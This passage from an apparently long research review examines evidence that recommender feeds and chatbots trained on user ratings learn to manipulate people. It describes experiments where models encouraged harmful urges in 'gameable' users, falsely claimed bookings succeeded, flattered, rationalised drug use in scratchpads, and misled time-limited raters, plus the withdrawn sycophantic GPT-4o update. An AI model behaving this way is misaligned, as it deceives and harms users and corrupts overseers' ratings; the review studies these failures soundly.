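Several teams have since changed what real people see. In the best-known trials, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change users' feeds on both platforms during the 2020 US election. One trial replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people then saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but there was no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related trials that removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

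These results are weaker evidence against Russell than they seem, because they come from switching an algorithm off, and people who had already changed might stay changed. Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility on X, formerly Twitter, which let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Some had used the ranked feed before and some had not, so the experiment measured the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

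Switching the algorithm on increased people's engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). It also moved their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed which party people supported or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

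Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from whom people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users who were switched onto it began following those accounts. They would have kept seeing such posts after returning to a chronological feed. In a subsample, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't. This would also explain Meta's null results. But people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who don't. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but can't rule out differences in unrecorded ones, such as personality.

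The X experiment is the best evidence so far that a company's live ranked feed can change people in ways that last after the exposure ends. It gives much less support to the rest of Russell's argument, which concerns people becoming more extreme and easier to predict. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in one direction, concentrated among Republicans and independents, and no rise in hostility between the parties. They did not measure whether the changed users' clicks were easier to predict. The feed also could have favoured conservative activists without having learned a strategy. Its posts had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so popularity could account for much of the effect. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, though an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured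 right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

Other researchers have written their own ranking rules and applied them through a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it. In a 2025 study, Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. They found that showing fewer of these posts for ten days reduced affective polarisation by about two points on a 100-point scale.

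In a far longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed, while another added news from sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, which would undo about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the US.

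That effect is small, and it barely reached statistical significance in a study with ten main outcomes. The trial found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones, so the effects might be larger if a platform made the same changes for everyone.

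In this trial, the alternative that added politically varied news was one of only two that significantly reduced polarisation by themselves. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, posts from the other side increase polarisation. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the trial measured feelings about parties while the simulation models clicks, and balanced news is milder than a run of partisan posts. Still, an agent that tried to polarise real people by showing them posts from the other side might fail.

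If a ranking system has learned a subtle long-run strategy for keeping people on a platform, changing its choices for months ought to drive some of them away. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform already maximizes use. The rise on X is mild evidence that its system isn't finely tuned to manipulate people into staying longer, at least on desktop computers. A system tuned to produce replies could still be very good at producing them.

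The evidence on YouTube is thinner. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) drew the conclusion in their title, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, from naturalistic experiments. Stray and colleagues group this work with studies on simulated platforms, which they consider inconclusive and perhaps unlike everyday use. The experiments also tested only short-term exposure, while Russell's argument depends on nudges that add up over time. Later studies weakened a related worry, that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to extreme channels. They found that viewers often reach such channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

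### What people click on and what they say they want

A feed can serve people badly without changing them. This has been easier to study, because researchers can ask users whether they want what the feed shows them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it.

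That last question makes the study useful here, because earlier studies had found that ranking algorithms favour emotional posts but left open whether people would choose those posts themselves. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and that these left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet readers did not prefer the political tweets it selected to those in the chronological feed. When the researchers assembled a third feed from the tweets that people said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility. It may also have contained more that people already agreed with, which would be a drawback of ranking by stated preferences.

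In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X users' feeds with their deeper values. In September and October 2024 they asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to judge which values each post expressed. They then correlated the users' values with those in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Posts from accounts that people followed matched their own values moderately well, at 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly opposed to theirs, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

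Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. Epstein and colleagues cite an estimate that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. When a user argues with a post, the algorithm may therefore show them more posts of the same kind, and if they argue with those too, it may show them still more. The data on this are sparse, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

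If they are right, the user in this loop keeps the same values throughout, and the feed gets worse because the algorithm misinterprets her replies. The loop meets the report's three-part test for tampering through people, since her replies raise the signal, the target doesn't improve, and the pattern persists because replies score well. It is a simple case, in which the system provokes a reaction and is rewarded for it. Russell's more alarming mechanism, in which the system gains by changing her values, isn't needed to explain it.

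### What would settle the question

There is good evidence that ranking affects users. Randomised experiments on real platforms have changed how much people use them, whom they follow and some of what they think, though the effects on attitudes are mostly small and several large trials found none. There is also fairly good evidence that ranking by engagement doesn't match what people say they want, at least for political posts on Twitter and X. Nobody has shown that a deployed recommender learned to change its users because doing so raised its score. Only simulations have shown this, and in each one the researchers set up the users so that the recommender could change them and raise its score by doing so.

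It remains a live possibility. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, large platforms including Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders.

Researchers outside the platforms can't get much further by themselves. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, which avoided doubts about the company's influence on their results. But they had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they used, and their sample was too small to compare many kinds of user. A platform can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

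With a platform's cooperation, researchers could randomly assign new users to the ranked feed or a plain one for six months, then give both groups the same feed and count clicks. If people from the ranked feed clicked more on the same posts, the ranking would have changed them in a way that raises the recommender's score. Researchers could also test Russell's point about predictability by checking whether one fixed model predicts the ranked-feed group's clicks better than the other group's. The experiment would need new users because existing ones may already have changed, as the experiment on X showed. It would also need complete records of what each person saw and did, on phones as well as computers.

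A positive result would not show whether the recommender had learned to produce the change. To approximate the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a platform could fit a model of its users, as Carroll and colleagues did, and train two copies of its recommender on simulated users. The users' preferences would respond to the feed in one copy's training, and change only as they would have anyway in the other's. Where the two copies make different recommendations, researchers could check which one the live system resembles. They would need the reward formula, the number of future steps it counts, and enough of the training code to rerun it.

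The strongest evidence would be posts that the live system shows even though the user is unlikely to click on them, and that make later clicks more likely, because immediate popularity can't explain why they were shown. The long run of right-wing posts shown to left-wing users fit this pattern. A live system may also show unfamiliar topics to find out what the user likes, so researchers would have to show that it keeps choosing such posts after it has enough data to predict the user's tastes. Looking only for such posts would miss any that both get an immediate click and change the user, because the system loses no clicks by showing them.

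Learning may also happen in how a platform chooses its recommender. Milli and colleagues note that platforms routinely test new ranking algorithms on some of their users and keep the versions that bring people back. Krueger and colleagues simulated this kind of selection. To find out whether it has favoured versions that change users, researchers would need the records of those trials and of the decisions that followed. For each version that won, they could ask how much of its lead came from users it had changed, and whether it would have won without them.

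## Do chatbots trained on user ratings learn to manipulate the people who rate them?

A recommender influences people only through what it picks for them, while a chatbot can also argue, flatter and lie. Many chatbot apps put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and companies have good reasons to train on these ratings. Users provide them for free, happier users spend more time on the product, and the training could help tailor answers to each person.

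Some people will give a thumbs-up to an answer that harms them. To show that a chatbot has learned to exploit these people, researchers must also show that training made harmful answers more common because those people liked them. So far, researchers have observed this whole process only with simulated users.

### The training loop

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2024, for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. The experiment then repeated these steps:

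1. The model holds a batch of conversations with simulated users.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. A program labels the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", and ignores the rest.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the model more likely to write answers like the first group and less likely to write answers like the second.
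5. The updated model holds a new batch of conversations.

The loop simulates a company that releases a chatbot, collects ratings, retrains the chatbot and releases it again. The loop ended when the ratings stopped rising.

Out of 160 conversations, ten would get a thumbs-up and ten a thumbs-down. An answer therefore gets a thumbs-up for scoring better than the others, even if its score is low. Suppose most answers to a smoker firmly recommend quitting and score 4, while a few are slightly more indulgent and score 5. The indulgent answers become the good examples, and the next round starts from a more indulgent model.

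The training had no special method for finding harmful answers and relied on random variation between answers. In many cases, the model's safety training discouraged exactly the answers that would score highest. Williams and colleagues were therefore surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

### Four kinds of conversation

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so that the model being trained never met the same one twice. They fell into four settings:

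| Setting | What the user brings | What earns a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful urge, such as returning to a drug | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, which the booking tool fails to process | No mention of the error | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
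| Action advice | Doubts about doing something risky | The good mood of users who go ahead | Play down the risks |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | Agree, however extreme the view |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also supplied the ratings, except in action advice, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

Before the training, almost all of the model's answers were unproblematic, except for some of its advice about what to do and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Afterwards, they were often alarming. When a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it to buy more cards, the model called the plan clever and advised her on hiding the theft. When a couple wanted a table for their anniversary, the model said it had booked one, although the restaurant's system was down.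 A transplant patient was thinking of skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug, and the model suggested trusting their gut. When a user asked whether political violence is sometimes necessary, the model cited Stalin as an example of what force can achieve.

The booking setting made concealment easy. The model was told that users couldn't see error messages, and the simulated rater was told that the user doesn't like errors. But the model had the same instructions before training, when it told the user about a technical problem in the researchers' published example, so the instructions alone don't explain the lying.

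Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice setting, users who take the risky action always enjoy it. Still, action advice is the closest of the four settings to Russell's worry about recommenders. The advice changes what the user does, the action changes the user's mood, and the mood raises the next rating. In the other settings, the model only has to please or mislead users until they rate the answer.

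The same pattern appeared in the three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers tried, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour also spread to settings where the model had received no ratings. For instance, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings. Screening the training conversations for harm reduced the problem in some settings but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the manipulation.

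### Singling out 2% of users

In the first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful methods could get them to give a positive rating. Everyone is gameable in the booking setting because no user can see whether the booking went through. It is much less plausible that everyone is gameable in therapy talk, where many people would prefer a hard truth to approval of a habit they know is bad for them.

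Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, gameable users and everyone else. For conversations about overspending, they told the simulated rater that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm the spending and that the others wanted the chatbot to advise against it. The chatbot never saw these instructions, but it did see a short profile of each user, much like the information a commercial chatbot's memory feature provides. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

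Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate answers. The researchers showed the trained model two versions of a man named Mateo, who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. When his profile described him as independent, the model praised him for facing up to his anger and offered to help him understand it. When it described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

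To see why training would favour this, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8.

| What the chatbot does | Gameable users' rating | Other users' rating | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

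Targeting gameable users raises the overall average rating by only 0.08 points compared with giving everyone good advice, so a company watching that average might never notice. But it raises the rating among those users by 4 points, and training can pick up a difference that large if the data includes enough of them. If they made up 2% of a service's users, ten million rated conversations would include about 200,000 of theirs.

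The model also has to distinguish between users. With these numbers, encouragement has the higher expected reward only when the chance that the user is gameable is above 60%. Williams and colleagues also caution in the 2025 version of their paper that the incentive to target people depends partly on how easy they are to identify.

The researchers tested this by changing the clues to which users were gameable, with half of the users in that group. When they removed the profiles and left only faint hints in the user's message, the model distinguished the groups poorly after one message but easily after two. In another variant, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. About one in five of the harmful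 conversations was therefore with someone who would have preferred good advice.

In one variant, the only clue to whether a user was gameable was their favourite colour. Gameable users liked red, and the others liked blue. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in people who wore red football boots but not in people who carried blue whistles. It learned this faster than when the profiles included the word "gullible", perhaps because that word had made it more careful.

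The colour experiment is the strongest evidence that the ratings caused the behaviour. Nothing in the model's earlier training would link the colour red with encouragement to steal or take drugs, whereas a model might flatter a needy user because it has read many conversations in which people do that. The third condition for tampering through people is that the behaviour persists because it raises the score, and this experiment meets it much more clearly than a transcript from a commercial chatbot could.

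Limiting what chatbots know about their users could prevent some manipulation but not all of it. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll (2024) says that any information about particular users lets a model exploit their particular weaknesses. But a company can't hide the weaknesses that everyone shares, because the model learns about them from the ratings. The model needed no user profiles to lie about bookings, for example, because those lies worked on everyone.

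### How the model justified its answers

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained on therapy conversations, with 10% gameable users, to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. They told it to keep asking itself why it had each goal. The model had never used a scratchpad during training, so the ratings had not directly shaped what it wrote there.

In its scratchpad, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. To test how far this would go, the researchers invented a user who had always opposed taking methamphetamine, and added that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. The model usually recommended it anyway. In one scratchpad, it wrote that the doctors were wrong. In another, it reversed the facts and wrote that the doctors expected him to die if he did *not* take the drug. The model advised against the drug in only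 one of 20 attempts. This was the only case in which the researchers saw reasoning change a harmful recommendation.

The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who construct elaborate reasons for what they already want to do. When they asked the model whether recommending substance use is ever excusable, it answered that it never is, so it had not simply lost the knowledge that drugs are dangerous.

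In a few cases, the model openly described exploitation in its scratchpad. One scratchpad included a plan to validate a user's beliefs so that he would keep coming back to therapy. That looks like intent to manipulate, but Williams and colleagues are cautious because earlier research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The usual pattern may be a bigger problem for monitoring than open scheming, because a reviewer searching for malicious plans would mostly find the model saying that it wanted to help.

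### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

Simulated users rated all of these answers. Williams and colleagues reply that their result doesn't require the simulation to be right about most people. If even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, a chatbot may learn during training to identify and target them, as happened in the 2% experiment.

Williams and colleagues think such a minority is plausible for several reasons. People like answers that support their views. They rate an answer immediately, but the harm may come later, and they can't see everything the chatbot does. Some may reward harmful behaviour on purpose to corrupt the model. The researchers add that an experiment with real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult, since it would have repeatedly exposed people to a chatbot that was learning to encourage things like drug use.

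This is a good reply to the objection that the simulated users were too extreme to be informative, but it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice. The simulated gameable users had explicit instructions to prefer harmful support, and every conversation received a rating. Real people are less consistent and often don't rate answers, so the signal from a vulnerable minority would be noisier. In most settings, the agent and the rater also started as the same model, which may have made it easier for the agent to learn what the rater liked.

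The experiments provide little evidence about slow manipulation over many conversations. The model had one turn in the therapy talk and politics settings and two turns in the other two. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and the longer conversations didn't make the model significantly more harmful. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That prediction is reasonable, but their experiments don't support it or count much against it.

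### Winning over buyers, voters and readers

A company may care less about ratings than about what people do after reading a message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. They based each message on a real product description, candidate biography or news article and told the models to stay truthful.

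GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, each of whom read two messages and chose one. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The other method also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

El and Zou then compared the models with their untrained versions. The trained models won more often, by up to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second training method:

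| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

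The models' behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The paper's abstract reports relative changes, which sound larger than the absolute ones. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so at one pitch per product that would be a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is much more substantial, from roughly 17 posts to 49. The abstract also pairs some numbers from different models, such as Llama's 4.9% gain in votes and Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

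The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, training still increased populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales. On average, though, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested a trained model's messages on real people, which makes their evidence stronger in one respect than that of Williams and colleagues. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, so what the model had learned from simulated buyers also worked on real ones. But few of its pitches contained false claims, so most of the advantage probably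 came from better writing. El and Zou suggest that real audiences might punish fabrications if they could check them against outside knowledge.

Whether this counts as tampering depends on the target. If a company wants only sales, a false pitch that sells the product meets the target, although it harms the buyer. El and Zou instructed their models to be truthful as well as persuasive, but the audience's choices measured only persuasion. If the target includes truthfulness, false claims that helped a model win would be tampering through people. El and Zou found that bigger wins usually went with bigger increases in harmful content, but training on any examples might have made the models less truthful. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate that effect from the effect of training on messages the audience preferred.

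### What real users reward

The best evidence about ratings from real users comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations without reading users' raw messages. They looked for conversations that could disempower people by giving them false beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values.

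Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Severe cases were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, the chatbot confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and advised them how many hours to wait before sending them. These users came back repeatedly for the next message.

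Sharma and colleagues then examined the conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. A company that trained on these ratings alone would risk reinforcing the behaviour.

The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that people liked these answers *because* they were disempowering. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 90% of the conversations they rate about relationships and 70% of those about spreadsheets. Disempowering conversations are more often about relationships, so they would be rated above average even if nobody preferred disempowering answers. A fairer test would show people two answers to the same question, only one of which respects their judgement. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

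Sharma and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a second test, which used invented prompts and no real users. They tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It still sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user, and it didn't reliably discourage such answers. A chatbot trained with this model could pick up the same bias even if no user ever rated its answers.

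Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the risk of harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what happened next. In some cases, though, they could see that users had sent messages the chatbot drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would have recorded only the user's satisfaction with the draft. Sharma and colleagues also consider another explanation for the ratings: many people want to defer to someone else. Deferring isn't always a mistake, and a high rating from someone who wants to defer may accurately reflect what that person wants.

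### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

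OpenAI's explanation makes this the most important case for understanding what chatbots learn from ratings. The company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

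Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI first gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results looked good. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

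A preference for agreeable answers could therefore have affected the outcome twice, first by shaping the model during training and then by helping it win the comparison. The second effect resembles the selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. It would remain even if OpenAI stopped training on thumbs ratings but kept choosing models by how much users liked them.

By the three-part test, this is a strong candidate for tampering through people. Users' clicks counted toward the score, and OpenAI concluded that the model had become worse. It is less certain that the clicks caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The most direct test would have been a comparison with the same update without the new signal, but OpenAI didn't publish one. It also didn't report that the model singled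 out vulnerable people, as the model in the 2% experiment did. OpenAI's account supports the milder claim that ratings helped to make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic.

User feedback also helped expose the problem, as OpenAI monitored it along with other signals over the weekend after the launch. It isn't clear why the small trial had looked so positive. Perhaps users find agreement pleasant in a single answer, and irritating or worrying only when it appears everywhere. The trial's measures may also have been too crude. OpenAI says its comparisons lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

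### Signs from other chatbots

A trend in the ratings data from Claude also fits the idea that public chatbots have learned harmful behaviour from their users, but it is weak evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Training might have made the newer models more willing to go along with users, but users might also have come to trust chatbots with more personal matters, or different people might have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model.

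Williams and colleagues also realised, while writing their paper, that the best-known cases as of 2024 of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something extremely harmful had happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. One was run by Chai Research, which had described training its chatbots for engagement. The published screenshots from that case resemble what the simulated therapy users saw, and Williams and colleagues think engagement training could have produced the chatbot's responses by working against its safety training.

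That is a reason to investigate these companies' training, but the evidence consists of a few cases that became known because they ended badly. In another prominent case, the platform hadn't disclosed whether it trained on user feedback. Models trained only to imitate human writing already tend to agree with people, so a chatbot may also encourage someone in a crisis without having learned that this raises its ratings.

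## Can a model mislead the paid raters who label its training data?

Many of the problems with thumbs-up buttons arise because the chatbot is talking to the person who rates it. An obvious remedy is to have someone else rate the answers. Developers often pay people to compare answers to other people's questions, or to mark the answers right or wrong.

A paid rater is harder to exploit than a user. The model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can't learn to flatter the gullible ones and give good advice to the others. The conversation also doesn't involve the rater's own bad habits. But some weaknesses are common to nearly everyone. When a critic of his work on user feedback suggested treating users and raters separately, Micah Carroll replied that such weaknesses should affect paid annotators too. He gave two examples: people are susceptible to sycophancy, and they see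 only part of what a model does. There is some evidence for susceptibility to sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of existing preference data found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

A model may even learn to exploit a weakness more easily when raters share it. If only 2% of raters reward a trick, most labels count against it or are unaffected by it, but if every rater falls for it, the labels consistently favour it.

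### Raters with three minutes to spare

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at convincing raters than at being right (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one task, a small model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers already had correct answers to the reading questions from readers without a time limit, and they checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per program.

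No human rated the answers during training. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models trained on earlier human judgements. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This roughly imitated how raters worked in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

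Human raters then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether a model gave an answer before or after the training. For the reading task, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

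| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. Raters who guessed at random would have been wrong half the time, so raters in the first column did worse than chance with the trained model.

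The raters worked at least as hard on the trained models' output. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

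Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading arguments.

### A dispute over the set-up

The experiment looked like a natural case of the problem because the researchers had not asked for deception and described their training as standard. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the training was standard. They had planned to build on the work, and at first they reproduced the pattern on the reading task, where reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

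They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the passages average about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and it judged the text insufficient in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so there was little to learn except how to sound convincing.

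Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They conclude that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern, but one of their tests does not fit this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, yet its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. So the older model or the older prompts must also have contributed to the original pattern. They did not separate these two causes, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days.

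Wen's team told critics that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, since real raters also work with limited information. That is a fair defence of a reward model that can't see the passage, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. It is a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, which no developer would want to do and the original paper doesn't mention.

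The critics did not repeat the study with human raters, and they did not retrain models on the programming task or with the other reading reward. The programming result is less affected, because the code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions. But the code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to check.

The finding about people holds up. Real raters approved wrong answers more often when they came from models trained to satisfy an automatic stand-in for raters. This is evidence about a mechanism, but it does not fully meet the three-part test for tampering through people, because the raters' verdicts never fed back into the score. The claim that ordinary training has this effect does not hold up, and neither do the exact effect sizes. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates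 an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings.

The dispute also suggests that a model is more likely to mislead raters when it can't raise its score by being right. The repaired experiment shows that a model with that option has less to gain from persuasion. Cutting the passages accidentally removed the option. A question too hard for the model could remove it too, if the raters can't answer it either.

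### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters with unlimited time can still be wrong if they can't see everything that happened. An agent may search the web, run commands and edit files, while the rater sees only a summary or a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an agent would learn from training on such ratings.

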